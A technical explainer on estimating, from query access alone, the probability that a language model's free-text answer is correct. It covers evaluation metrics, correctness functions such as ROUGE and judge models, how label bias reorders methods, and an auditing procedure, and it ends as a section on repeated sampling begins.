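# Estimating the probability that a language model's free-text answer is correct using only query access

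## The task and how an estimate is scored

Confidence estimation for a language model means assigning each answer a probability that it is correct. A model's wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, write that a reliable estimate could help someone decide whether to withhold the answer, check it against an outside source, or send the question to a stronger model or a human expert.

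Suppose a user asks a model through an API, "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?", and the model replies, "St. Louis, Missouri, hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics." The user may have ten thousand such questions, too many to look up, and so wants a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that each answer is correct. The user can send more prompts and read the replies, but cannot see the model's weights, its internal states or the probabilities it computed for each token. Researchers call this query access or black-box access.

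Research on classifiers that can decline to make doubtful predictions goes back at least to 1970, and *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) extends it to generated text. Confidence is harder to estimate for free text. A classifier assigns a probability to each label in a fixed list, but a language model can produce too many sentences to list, and many of them mean the same thing. The model may therefore strongly favor one answer while giving each wording of it a low probability. Access is also limited in practice, as Lin and colleagues point out, because companies offer many models only through APIs, and even downloadable models are often too large for most users to run.

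### The probability to estimate

Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, write the target as

P(λ(y, f(x)) ≥ θ | x)

Here x is the prompt (the Olympics question), f is the model, and f(x) is the text it returns. The reference answer y is the one a dataset records as correct, in this case "St. Louis". The function λ compares two pieces of text and returns a similarity between 0 (very different) and 1 (identical). An answer counts as correct if its similarity to y is at least θ, a threshold between 0 and 1. The bar before the final x means "given", so the whole expression is the probability, given the prompt, that the model's answer counts as correct.

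The threshold is needed because the reply and the reference answer almost never match word for word. Here the reply has eight words and the reference has two, but both name the same city. Pedapati and colleagues expect to tune θ to the similarity measure, the dataset and the model. The same reply can count as correct or incorrect depending on λ and θ.

Once the model has replied to a question, the reply and the reference answer are both fixed, so the event inside the brackets either holds or fails. The probability describes the uncertainty of someone who has the question and the reply but not the reference answer. An estimate can't be checked on one question, since a reply with a confidence of 0.8 should turn out wrong one time in five. Any test of the estimates therefore needs many questions with known answers. Where a dataset's answer is outdated or mistaken, the best possible estimate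 is one that predicts agreement with that answer.

### Confidence in an answer and uncertainty about a question

Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from confidence. Uncertainty, U(x), depends only on the question x and measures how widely the model's possible answers spread. Confidence, C(x, s), depends on both the question and a particular answer s. In their example, a model predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance σ² is a measure of uncertainty and is the same for every value y. A possible measure of confidence in a particular y is −|y − μ|/σ, which falls as y moves away from the mean.

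The same holds for text. Suppose the user asks the Olympics question ten times and gets "St. Louis" eight times and "Chicago" twice. A common measure of spread is the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each answer. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.50. It measures uncertainty about the question, so it is the same whichever answer the user sees. A confidence score can differ between the two answers, for instance if it is each answer's share of the replies. Lin and colleagues criticise earlier work for using uncertainty about a question to predict whether a specific response is right, and report that confidence is the more reliable indicator.

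The formula of Pedapati and colleagues has a small gap, because it conditions on the prompt x but not on the answer s. This makes no difference if a model always returns the same text for the same prompt. If the model samples its replies, the formula taken literally averages over all the answers the model might have given. The user needs the probability for the answer actually received, P(λ(y, s) ≥ θ | x, s). Pedapati and colleagues seem to intend this too, since they set out to estimate confidence for individual outputs.

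A wide spread of answers can come from an ambiguous question rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, in 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the team won the 2017 season's final in February 2018. Statisticians call this kind of spread aleatoric, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which more training data or a better model could reduce. Separating the two is difficult, and Lin and colleagues, like most others in the field, measure only the total.

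Researchers often turn an uncertainty score into a confidence score by reversing its order, so that the questions with the widest spread get the lowest confidence. Wang and Zhang do this to compare all methods on one scale. The reversed score can rank questions, but it is not a probability, and it still gives every answer to the same question the same value.

### What query access gives today

If an API returned the probability of every token, the user could multiply them to get the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer. Lin and colleagues present this product as the generated-text counterpart of a classifier's class probability. It requires no queries beyond the original, but it measures the probability of one wording, so a true answer that the model could phrase in many ways may score low. Another useful control is the temperature, which sets how random the choice of each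 token is. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often.

The leading providers now withhold both from users of many of their strongest models. According to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's developer guide to its GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, requests must leave out the temperature and "logprobs" options (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities) whenever the model reasons before it answers. Users can switch that reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6.1 Sol or on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI ranks as the most capable of the family.

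Anthropic's rules are similar. Under its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers omit the temperature, top_p and top_k settings, the last two of which restrict the choice to the most likely tokens. Some values of these settings return an error. The guide's baseline settings include no option for token probabilities, and the model's reasoning is always on. According to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5*, that earlier model's temperature must be 1.0 or unset, and its top_p must be unset or at least 0.99 and below 1.0.

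Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced token probabilities for Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform, but developers on Google's forum have since reported losing them. One, in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reports that a request that used to work now fails, and quotes an error message that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another developer gets token probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. A third, LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, found no field for them in Google's newer Interactions API, and someone replied that this was intended. Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, but these agree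 with one another, and the first quotes Google's own error message.

Google (2026) deprecated temperature, top_p and top_k in a changelog entry of 21 July. Deprecation normally means that a provider discourages a setting and plans to remove it. Schmalbach, a software developer who has written about the change, warns that a successful request does not prove that these settings still affect the application as they once did. Somebody who sets a temperature of 0.7, sees no error and collects ten replies may be measuring the spread at some other temperature.

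Despite these limits, anybody can still send the same prompt ten times, reword it, or ask the model how sure it is. But the limits affect how far published results carry over. Wang and Zhang note that methods based on uncertainty often take the final answer from a separate low-temperature run, and Pedapati and colleagues collect varied replies by switching between several ways of choosing tokens. A user of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can do neither, and must rely on the variation that the provider's fixed settings produce.

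### Discrimination and calibration

Wang and Zhang set two conditions for a good confidence score. The first concerns order: one answer should get a higher confidence than another exactly when it has the higher probability of being correct. This property is discrimination. The second concerns the numbers themselves. Among all answers with confidence q, a share q should be correct:

P(correct | C = q) = q

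This is calibration. If a method gives 0.8 to a thousand answers, about 800 of them should be right.

Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the use. Someone who has time to check only a hundred of a thousand answers needs just the ranking, to find the hundred with the lowest confidence. Someone who must weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of a delay needs probabilities that match how often the answers are correct. Lin and colleagues evaluate their measures by ranking alone and treat overconfidence as a separate problem, because they consider a score worth calibrating only if it already helps rank the answers.

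Researchers mostly report four scores. AUROC and AUARC measure discrimination, the expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, and the Brier score depends on both.

| Confidence | Answer | Squared error | Accuracy if the user keeps this answer and all those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 0.8 | right | 0.04 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
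| 0.4 | right | 0.36 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.2 | wrong | 0.04 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect answers accepted as the cut-off falls. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones have scores of 0.7 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and the correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score with no information has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, whatever share of the answers is correct.

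AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, measures average accuracy as the user discards the least confident answers one at a time. With all five answers kept, accuracy is 0.60. Dropping the answer with confidence 0.2, which was wrong, raises it to 0.75. Dropping the answer with confidence 0.4, which was right, lowers it to 0.67. The next answer dropped is wrong, so accuracy is 1.00 for the last two steps. The mean over the five steps is about 0.80.

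That figure means little without the model's accuracy beside it. If a user rejects answers at random, the expected accuracy of the rest stays where it began, so a worthless score has an expected AUARC equal to the accuracy a. The ceiling also depends on a. Suppose that a perfect ranking puts every correct answer ahead of every incorrect one, and that the user keeps a fraction t of a large number of answers. As long as t is at most a, everything kept is correct and the accuracy is 1. Beyond that point the kept answers include all the correct ones, a fraction a of the whole, and the accuracy is a/t. The area is the sum of the two parts:

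∫₀ᵃ 1 dt + ∫ₐ¹ (a/t) dt = a − a ln a = a(1 − ln a)

The AUARC ceiling is 0.91 for a model that is right 60% of the time, 0.66 for one that is right 30% of the time, and above 0.99 for one that is right 90% of the time. An AUARC of 0.80 is close to perfect for a model with 45% accuracy, whose ceiling is 0.81, but no better than chance for a model with 80% accuracy. Differences in AUARC across models or datasets therefore mostly reflect how often the models are right. With only five answers the steps are coarse, and a perfect ranking reaches 0.87, slightly below the 0.91 given by the formula. The example's score is about three quarters of the way from the chance level of 0.60 to 0.87.

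Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. For example, five answers can be split into two bins of equal width, below and above 0.5. The upper bin holds the answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their mean confidence is 0.80 and their accuracy is 0.667, so the gap is 0.133. The lower bin holds the answers with confidences of 0.4 and 0.2. Their mean confidence is 0.30 and their accuracy is 0.50, so the gap is 0.20. The ECE is therefore 3/5 × 0.133 + 2/5 × 0.20 = 0.16.

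The ECE depends heavily on the number of bins. With one bin, the ECE of these five answers is 0, because their mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.6. With ten bins, each answer falls in its own bin and the ECE rises to 0.36. The number of bins matters less in real evaluations, which have hundreds or thousands of answers, but an ECE is still hard to interpret unless the binning is reported. In a small sample, even a perfectly calibrated method will show some error.

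The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the correctness label, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared errors in the table sum to 0.94, and a fifth of that is 0.188. Lower is better. If an answer's true probability of being correct is p and the method states c, the expected squared error is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

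The first term is zero only when c = p, so a method cannot improve its expected score by reporting a number above or below p. The second term remains even when c = p. It is small when p is near 0 or 1, so a method that separates correct answers from incorrect ones gets a better Brier score.

Three other ways of scoring the same five answers show how the measures come apart.

| Confidence stated | AUROC | AUARC | ECE, two bins | Brier score |
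|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.188 |
| Half of those values | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.287 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

Halving every confidence preserves the order of the answers, so AUROC and AUARC do not change, but calibration error and Brier score get worse. In the third row, every answer gets the model's average accuracy, 0.6, as its confidence. This method is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 60% of the answers are right, but it is useless for deciding which answers to trust because it gives them all the same confidence. Its AUROC is 0.5 and its AUARC equals the accuracy. Its Brier score is 0.24, compared with 0.188 for the original confidences, because a constant forecast equal to the accuracy a always has a Brier score of a(1 − a). A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a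 method works, and the constant forecast is the first baseline that any method should beat.

### The datasets

All four scores need questions with reference answers. In question answering the reference is usually a few words long, and it is often clear what would count as a match. A reference summary is one of many that a competent writer could have produced, so similarity to it says less about whether another summary is correct. Most of the evidence comes from eight datasets:

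- TriviaQA has questions by quiz enthusiasts, with short answers and a list of accepted variants for each.
- Natural Questions has queries that people really typed into Google's search engine, with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia.
- SQuAD has questions about a Wikipedia passage that the prompt includes. One passage on the Normans comes with the question "In what country is Normandy located?"
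- CoQA has conversations about a passage, in which a later question may make sense only in light of the earlier ones.
- HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- SimpleQA has short factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer, which OpenAI selected to be hard for the models of 2024.
- CNN/Daily Mail has news articles from the two outlets, with the editors' bullet-point highlights as the reference summary.
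- XSum has BBC articles, each with a reference summary of one sentence.

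## Deciding whether a free-text answer is correct

Datasets have thousands of questions, so a program usually assigns the correctness labels by comparing each answer with the reference answer. The simplest rule, exact matching, accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference apart from capitalization and punctuation, so it rejects the full-sentence reply about the 1904 Olympics. TriviaQA's lists of accepted variants help with alternative spellings, but no list can cover every sentence that names the right city.

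Word matching suited older systems better. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that researchers originally used word-matching measures to evaluate models trained on the same dataset, which had learned to answer in the style of its reference answers. A chat model without that training often replies in full sentences. The correctness function λ therefore has to ignore differences in wording but still catch differences in fact. Two answers that differ by one word may differ only in wording or may state different facts.

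### Four correctness functions

ROUGE-L counts shared words. Chin-Yew Lin published the ROUGE family of measures in 2004 for scoring summaries. The L stands for longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the answer has n words, the reference has m, and their longest common subsequence has L. Precision is L/n, the share of the answer's words that match, and recall is L/m, the share of the reference's words that match. Most studies use the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two:

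F1 = 2L / (n + m)

For the Olympics reply, n is 8, m is 2 and L is 2, so the F1 score is 4/10, or 0.40.

BERTScore also gives credit for words that are similar but not identical. A neural network called BERT turns each token in the answer and the reference into a vector that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore then matches each answer token to the reference token whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Precision is the average of these similarities. Swapping the two texts gives recall, and F1 combines precision and recall as before. A synonym can score nearly as well as the original word, but so can a wrong word of the same kind, since two dates or two cities tend to have similar vectors. A related function, SentenceBERT similarity, turns each text into a single vector and takes the cosine between the two.

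AlignScore uses a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained to assess whether one text agrees with another. Its training data came from several language tasks, including natural language inference, paraphrasing and fact verification. The output is a continuous score, and Santilli and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 to decide whether an answer is correct.

A judge model is a general language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the evaluated model's answer, and is instructed to assess how well the two answers match. The instructions vary between studies. Lin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 one match rated 100 and one mismatch rated 0, had it rate the answer's consistency with the reference on the same scale, and counted ratings above 70 as correct. Santilli and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B return a yes-or-no verdict. Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion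 of Progress*, had GPT-4o mini choose between "correct", "incorrect" and "refuse", and treated a refusal as a wrong answer.

Such a judge is given the reference answer, so its task is much easier than deciding from memory whether an answer is true. But a user's ten thousand new questions have no reference answers, so the judge can't label the model's answers to them, and the user has to rely on the confidence estimate instead.

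### How the 0.3 threshold spread

Many studies count an answer as right when its ROUGE score is above 0.3. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used this rule with ROUGE-L on TriviaQA and CoQA. They report reaching the same conclusions with exact matching and with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words in any order.

Pedapati and colleagues use the same threshold for their main results and cite Lin and colleagues as precedent. The citation is misleading because Lin and colleagues took their main labels from the GPT-3.5 judge, with its threshold of 0.7, and mention ROUGE-L as the heuristic that Kuhn and colleagues had used before them. Pedapati and colleagues also don't specify which ROUGE variant they used for their labels, writing only "rouge score".

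Researchers have also used the same threshold with different measures. Janiak and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Farquhar and others for their ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, but Santilli and colleagues list that paper as using 0.3 with the SQuAD F1 score, which ignores word order. They also list studies that set the ROUGE-L threshold at 0.5 and others that try values from 0.1 to 1.0. Two AUROCs reported "with ROUGE labels" may therefore be based on different definitions of a correct answer.

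### What the threshold does to real answers

If the answer is "The capital of France is Paris" and the reference is "Paris", the answer has six words, the reference has one, and they share one, so the F1 score is 2/7, or 0.29. This is just under the threshold of 0.3, so the rule labels a correct answer as incorrect. The rule also labels the wrong date "14 March 1947" as correct when the reference is "12 March 1947", because two of the three words match and the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

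True answers fail because of their length. If an answer of n words contains a one-word reference, its score is 2/(n + 1). That is 0.33 for five words and 0.29 for six, so a true answer passes only if it has at most five words. More generally, an answer that contains all m words of the reference in order passes if n is below 17m/3, which allows up to 11 words for a two-word reference. Janiak and colleagues give the example "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", which has twelve words and scores 0.15 against the reference "1813". They report that this is the most frequent type of error with ROUGE.

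False answers pass most easily when they are short. One shared word is enough when the answer and the reference total six words or fewer, since 2/6 is above 0.3. "The Nile" passes against "the Amazon" because both contain "the". Another example from Janiak and colleagues, "23 episodes" against "24 episodes", scores 0.5. "Normandy is not in France" also passes against "France", with 0.33.

Pedapati and colleagues prompt the model for short answers, which keeps most correct answers from failing because of the length penalty. On TriviaQA, CoQA and SQuAD they ask for an answer in "less than 5 words", and on Natural Questions they give the model five example questions with short answers. A four-word answer that contains a one-word reference scores 0.40 and passes. The prompts don't prevent false answers from passing when they share a word with the reference, and may let more of them through by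 keeping answers short.

Such prompts also work only if the model follows them. Janiak and colleagues told two models to answer "as briefly as possible", but the models often didn't. The table shows the models' accuracy on Natural Questions and SQuAD under the two kinds of label, with and without five example answers in the prompt.

| Model and dataset | Examples in prompt | Accuracy by ROUGE-L above 0.3 | Accuracy by judge |
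|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | none | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | five | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | none | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | five | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | five | 22.0% | 18.3% |

Without examples, the ROUGE rule rejects most of the Mistral answers that the judge accepts. Examples bring the two closer because they show the model the format of the references. In the last row, the ROUGE rule gives the higher accuracy, so its errors don't always lower a model's measured accuracy.

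### Why a probability needs its λ and θ

Any answer with a similarity of at least 0.5 also has a similarity of at least 0.3. Raising the threshold can therefore turn a label of 1 into a 0, but never a 0 into a 1. For every question x and answer s,

P(λ(y, s) ≥ 0.5 | x, s) ≤ P(λ(y, s) ≥ 0.3 | x, s)

The user can lower every confidence by choosing a stricter θ, without changing the model or its answers. Five deliberately awkward answers show how much the labels can change. The last column uses ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which requires the answer to contain every word of the reference in order. "Elevation" is from Janiak and colleagues, who count it as equivalent to "relief" in a question about what topographic maps show.

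| Answer | Reference | In fact | F1 | F1 above 0.3 | F1 above 0.5 | Recall of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | Paris | right | 0.29 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 14 March 1947 | 12 March 1947 | wrong | 0.67 | right | right | wrong |
| St. Louis, Missouri, hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics | St. Louis | right | 0.40 | right | wrong | right |
| Normandy is not in France | France | wrong | 0.33 | right | wrong | right |
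| Elevation | Relief | right | 0 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The model's measured accuracy is 60% with a threshold of 0.3 and 20% with a threshold of 0.5. A method that gave all five answers a confidence of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated with the first threshold and overconfident by 40 points with the second. The true accuracy is also 60%, but only one of the five labels is right with the 0.3 threshold, so a plausible overall accuracy is poor evidence that the individual labels are correct.

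For an estimator trained on these labels, a confidence of 0.6 means a 60% chance that ROUGE-L F1 exceeds 0.3. Whether the answer also has a 60% chance of being correct depends on how closely the labels match a careful person's judgement.

### Agreement with human raters

Santilli and colleagues tested this on 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B, 150 each to questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA. They asked four people to judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge. They then compared these ratings with the labels from seven correctness functions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

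The Qwen2.5-72B judge and AlignScore agreed best with the raters, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. Most of the commonly used word-overlap and vector-based functions did poorly. For ROUGE-L F1 and SentenceBERT similarity, agreement depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold changed with the dataset and with how wordy the answers were. A badly chosen threshold gives nearly all answers the same label, and some functions then showed no agreement with the raters. AlignScore agreed well with the raters across thresholds.

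The prompt in this study asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", the format that hurts ROUGE-L F1 most. F1 would probably have done better with Pedapati and colleagues' short-answer prompts. The judge also belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the answers, which could make the judge look more accurate than it is, although AlignScore is unrelated to that model and also did well. Extra words don't lower ROUGE-L recall, but Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could score well on it by listing several candidate answers, one of them right.

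Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. The labelers agreed with 40% of the ROUGE rule's "wrong" verdicts and 74% of the judge's. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that the labelers considered wrong, but ROUGE rejected more good answers. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these figures exaggerate ROUGE's failure rate on an ordinary sample.

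Another result from the same paper suggests that the threshold causes much of the problem. Janiak and colleagues measured how well the raw scores separated answers that the judge marked correct from the rest. Without examples in the prompt, ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama's answers and 0.83 for Mistral's, while BERTScore, which is designed to capture meaning, had only 0.77 and 0.73. ROUGE thus ranks answers fairly well, but a fixed cut-off at 0.3 loses part of that information when the answers are longer than the rule allows for.

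Judge models also make mistakes. Lin and colleagues checked their GPT-3.5 judge by hand on about a hundred answers per dataset and agreed with it on 98.0% of TriviaQA answers, 95.9% of Natural Questions answers and 90.9% of CoQA answers. With so few answers, the CoQA figure is compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%. Unlike ROUGE-L, the judge matched "GCC" to the Gulf Cooperation Council and counted a statement that some animals had been mean as equivalent to "no" for a question about whether they had been nice.

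In one case, the judge seems to have ignored the reference. The question was when standing for the national anthem became law, and the reference was "6/22/1942". GPT-3.5 answered that no federal law requires it and then, acting as the judge, gave this answer 100 out of 100. Lin and colleagues believe it relied on its own knowledge. The answer may be true, but the label is supposed to record whether it agrees with the reference.

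In another example, Lin and colleagues praise the judge for accepting an answer that is not clearly correct. Asked when the last bear in the UK was killed, a model answered that it was over a thousand years ago, in the 9th century. The reference was "c. 1000 AD", about a hundred years after the 9th century ended. Whether the answer is correct depends on how much precision the user needs, so using a different judge would not settle the question.

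### How biased labels reorder the methods

Some labelling errors do little harm to comparisons between methods. Let A be the AUROC that a confidence score would have with perfect labels. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the score, the result that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

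measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

When a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and a true AUROC of 0.70 as 0.66. Every method's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of methods stays the same as long as a + b is above 1. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula for labels that flip at random with a fixed probability.

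The ranking can change when the errors depend on something that also affects the confidence score, most obviously answer length. For example, suppose a model gives two two-word answers and two ten-word answers to questions with one-word references, and one answer of each length is right. A confidence score that is higher for shorter answers has an AUROC of 0.5 here, which is no better than chance. Under the ROUGE rule, only the short right answer counts as right. The length score places it above both ten-word answers and level with the other two-word answer, so the AUROC rises to 2.5/3, or 0.83.

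Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in a larger comparison of eight ways to estimate uncertainty, using four datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. Several of the methods correlated strongly with answer length. Two baselines that used only answer length, in tokens or in characters, were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or vector similarity, but came last when the labels came from AlignScore or the judge.

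Janiak and colleagues measured the size of the effect by scoring the same answers with ROUGE labels and with judge labels. The figures below are AUROCs for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, without examples in the prompt.

| Method | What it uses | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | one answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Mean length of ten answers | repeated queries | 0.890 | 0.643 |
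| Eigenscore | internal states | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | spread of meanings in ten answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Answer length is the best method in the table with ROUGE labels, but it scores 0.30 lower with judge labels. Semantic entropy goes from worst to best. In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences of Mistral's answers up to four times. This added no content, but it raised the AUROC with ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964.

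The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% fall in the AUROC of perplexity, but this divides the difference by the lower of the two values. As a share of the starting value, the fall is 31%. Averaged over three datasets, the AUROC of semantic entropy drops from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral but rises slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760, for Llama. Mistral's scores changed more, and ROUGE had also understated its accuracy the most, as expected if long answers are the cause. Wrong answers tended to be longer even with judge labels, so length still has some predictive value, and a method isn't wrong just because it correlates with length.

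A researcher can exploit these differences by choosing a correctness function that favours a particular method. Ielanskyi and colleagues tried this deliberately with 14 methods. They counted how often each method reached the top three in their question-answering tests, first with labels from several judges and then with whichever correctness function favoured that method. With the favourable function, 13 methods reached the top three more often. Perplexity's top-three rate rose from 12.5% to 44.4%, and answer length's rose from 31.2% to 56.2%.

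Pedapati and colleagues' approach may have this kind of weakness. Their labels depend on the ROUGE score between the answer and the reference, and some inputs to their confidence model are ROUGE scores between repeated answers. Long answers tend to score low on both, even when they are right, so part of the model's AUROC could come from detecting wordiness. Their short-answer prompts limit this risk, but only a test with different labels could show how much remains.

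### Remedies and their limits

Judge labels are the usual replacement, and averaging over several judges makes the results steadier. Ielanskyi and colleagues compute a method's AUROC separately with each judge's labels and average the results, varying both the judge models and their instructions. With one judge, the standard deviation of the result could reach 0.04, so a lead of 0.02 for one method over another may come from the choice of judge. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, as expected if their errors are independent. Adding judges does not remove errors they share, such as a bias toward a certain style.

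Santilli and colleagues raise a related concern about using the same model to judge answers and to estimate confidence in them. If the model has learned something false, it may assign high confidence to a wrong answer and then, as the judge, mark that answer correct. The anthem example shows the second of these errors. Using a judge from a different developer reduces the risk, though models trained on similar text may have learned the same falsehoods.

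Ielanskyi and colleagues also recommend tasks in which a program can check the answer exactly, such as code that must pass tests or mathematical problems with a verifiable solution. Labeling these answers requires no similarity measure. Most questions people ask can't be checked this way, and a method that works on code may not work on questions about history.

*MCQA-Eval* (2025) gets its labels from multiple-choice questions, where the dataset already records which option is right. The evaluator treats each option as if the model had written it and scores it with the confidence method. For a method based on repeated answers, this means sampling free-text replies to the question and measuring how well they agree with the option. A good method gives the right option a higher score than the wrong ones. The labels don't depend on λ or θ, and they require no judge. However, the wrong options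 were written for the test, and the model's own mistakes may be more plausible or more consistent across samples. The approach also can't test an uncertainty measure that gives every answer to a question the same score. It evaluates only confidence methods, so measuring the accuracy of a model's free-text answers still requires a correctness function.

Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, keep the similarity score but drop the threshold. Their criterion, rank-calibration, asks whether answers with lower uncertainty have higher average correctness, where correctness can be any number between 0 and 1. Let r(u) be the average correctness score of answers with uncertainty u. The uncertainty score is rank-calibrated if, for every u,

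P(U ≤ u) = P(r(U) ≥ r(u))

The left side is the share of answers with uncertainty no higher than u. The right side is the share whose expected correctness is at least as high as the expected correctness at u. The rank-calibration error is the average absolute difference between the two sides. Suppose that a third of the answers have low uncertainty, a third medium and a third high, and that their average ROUGE scores are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5. The left and right sides are then 1/3 and 1/3 for the low group, 2/3 and 1 for the medium group, and 1 and 2/3 for the high group. The error is (0 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3, or about 0.22.

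This removes the arbitrary θ but leaves λ. If the similarity score falls with length, a method that detects length will still score well. A constant uncertainty score also has zero error under this definition, because both sides equal 1, so the criterion, like ordinary calibration, needs a measure of discrimination beside it. It also doesn't give the probability that an answer is correct, and a user who must accept or reject an answer still has to decide what counts as correct.

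### Choosing and auditing a rule

Santilli and colleagues advise checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task. The same check works for every correctness function, and a few hundred labels are enough to find large errors. The following procedure includes this check in testing a confidence method on a set of questions with reference answers.

1. Write down what counts as correct before looking at any scores. Decide whether a right year with a wrong day is acceptable, whether a false detail spoils an otherwise right answer, and whether a refusal counts as wrong. Decide also what to do when the reference itself is mistaken or out of date.

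2. Collect answers with the model and prompt that will be in use. Draw about 200 of them at random. If two candidate rules disagree often, label some extra answers from those disagreements, but keep them out of the overall error rates, which they would distort.

3. Have two people label the answers independently, without seeing the confidence scores or the verdicts of any rule. Their agreement shows how clear the definition is. In Janiak and colleagues' study, the kappa between annotators was 0.80, and a rule can hardly be expected to do much better against any one of them. Let the two people discuss their disagreements and settle on a final label.

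4. Use half of the labelled answers to choose the function, the threshold and any judge instructions, and the other half to measure the errors. A threshold tuned and tested on the same answers looks better than it is. With 100 answers left for the test and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so a user who needs to separate two good rules should label more.

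5. Report errors in both directions. Suppose a rule labels 60% of answers right, and the audit finds that 95% of those really are right, as are 20% of the answers it labels wrong. The model's true accuracy is then about 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 65%.

6. Compare the rule's error rates for short and long answers, and for answers with high and low confidence. If they are similar, the formula for unrelated errors gives a rough correction. In the same example a is 0.95 and b is 0.80, so a measured AUROC of 0.75 points to a true value near 0.5 + 0.25/0.75, or 0.83. If the rule wrongly rejects long answers much more often than short ones, this correction doesn't apply and the user should change the rule.

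7. Fix the rule before comparing confidence methods, and record the function, the threshold, the judge's version and its full instructions. Then repeat the comparison with a second rule that makes different kinds of mistakes, such as ROUGE-L recall beside a judge. If the two rules put different methods first, label more answers by hand and compare the methods on those.

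## Asking the same question several times and measuring agreement

### Why disagreement signals error

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of France five times, and the model answers Paris three times, Lyon once and Marseille once. Only one answer can be right, so even a user who doesn't know the capital can tell that at least two of the five replies are wrong. Agreement proves less, because the model could answer Lyon all five times and be wrong each time.

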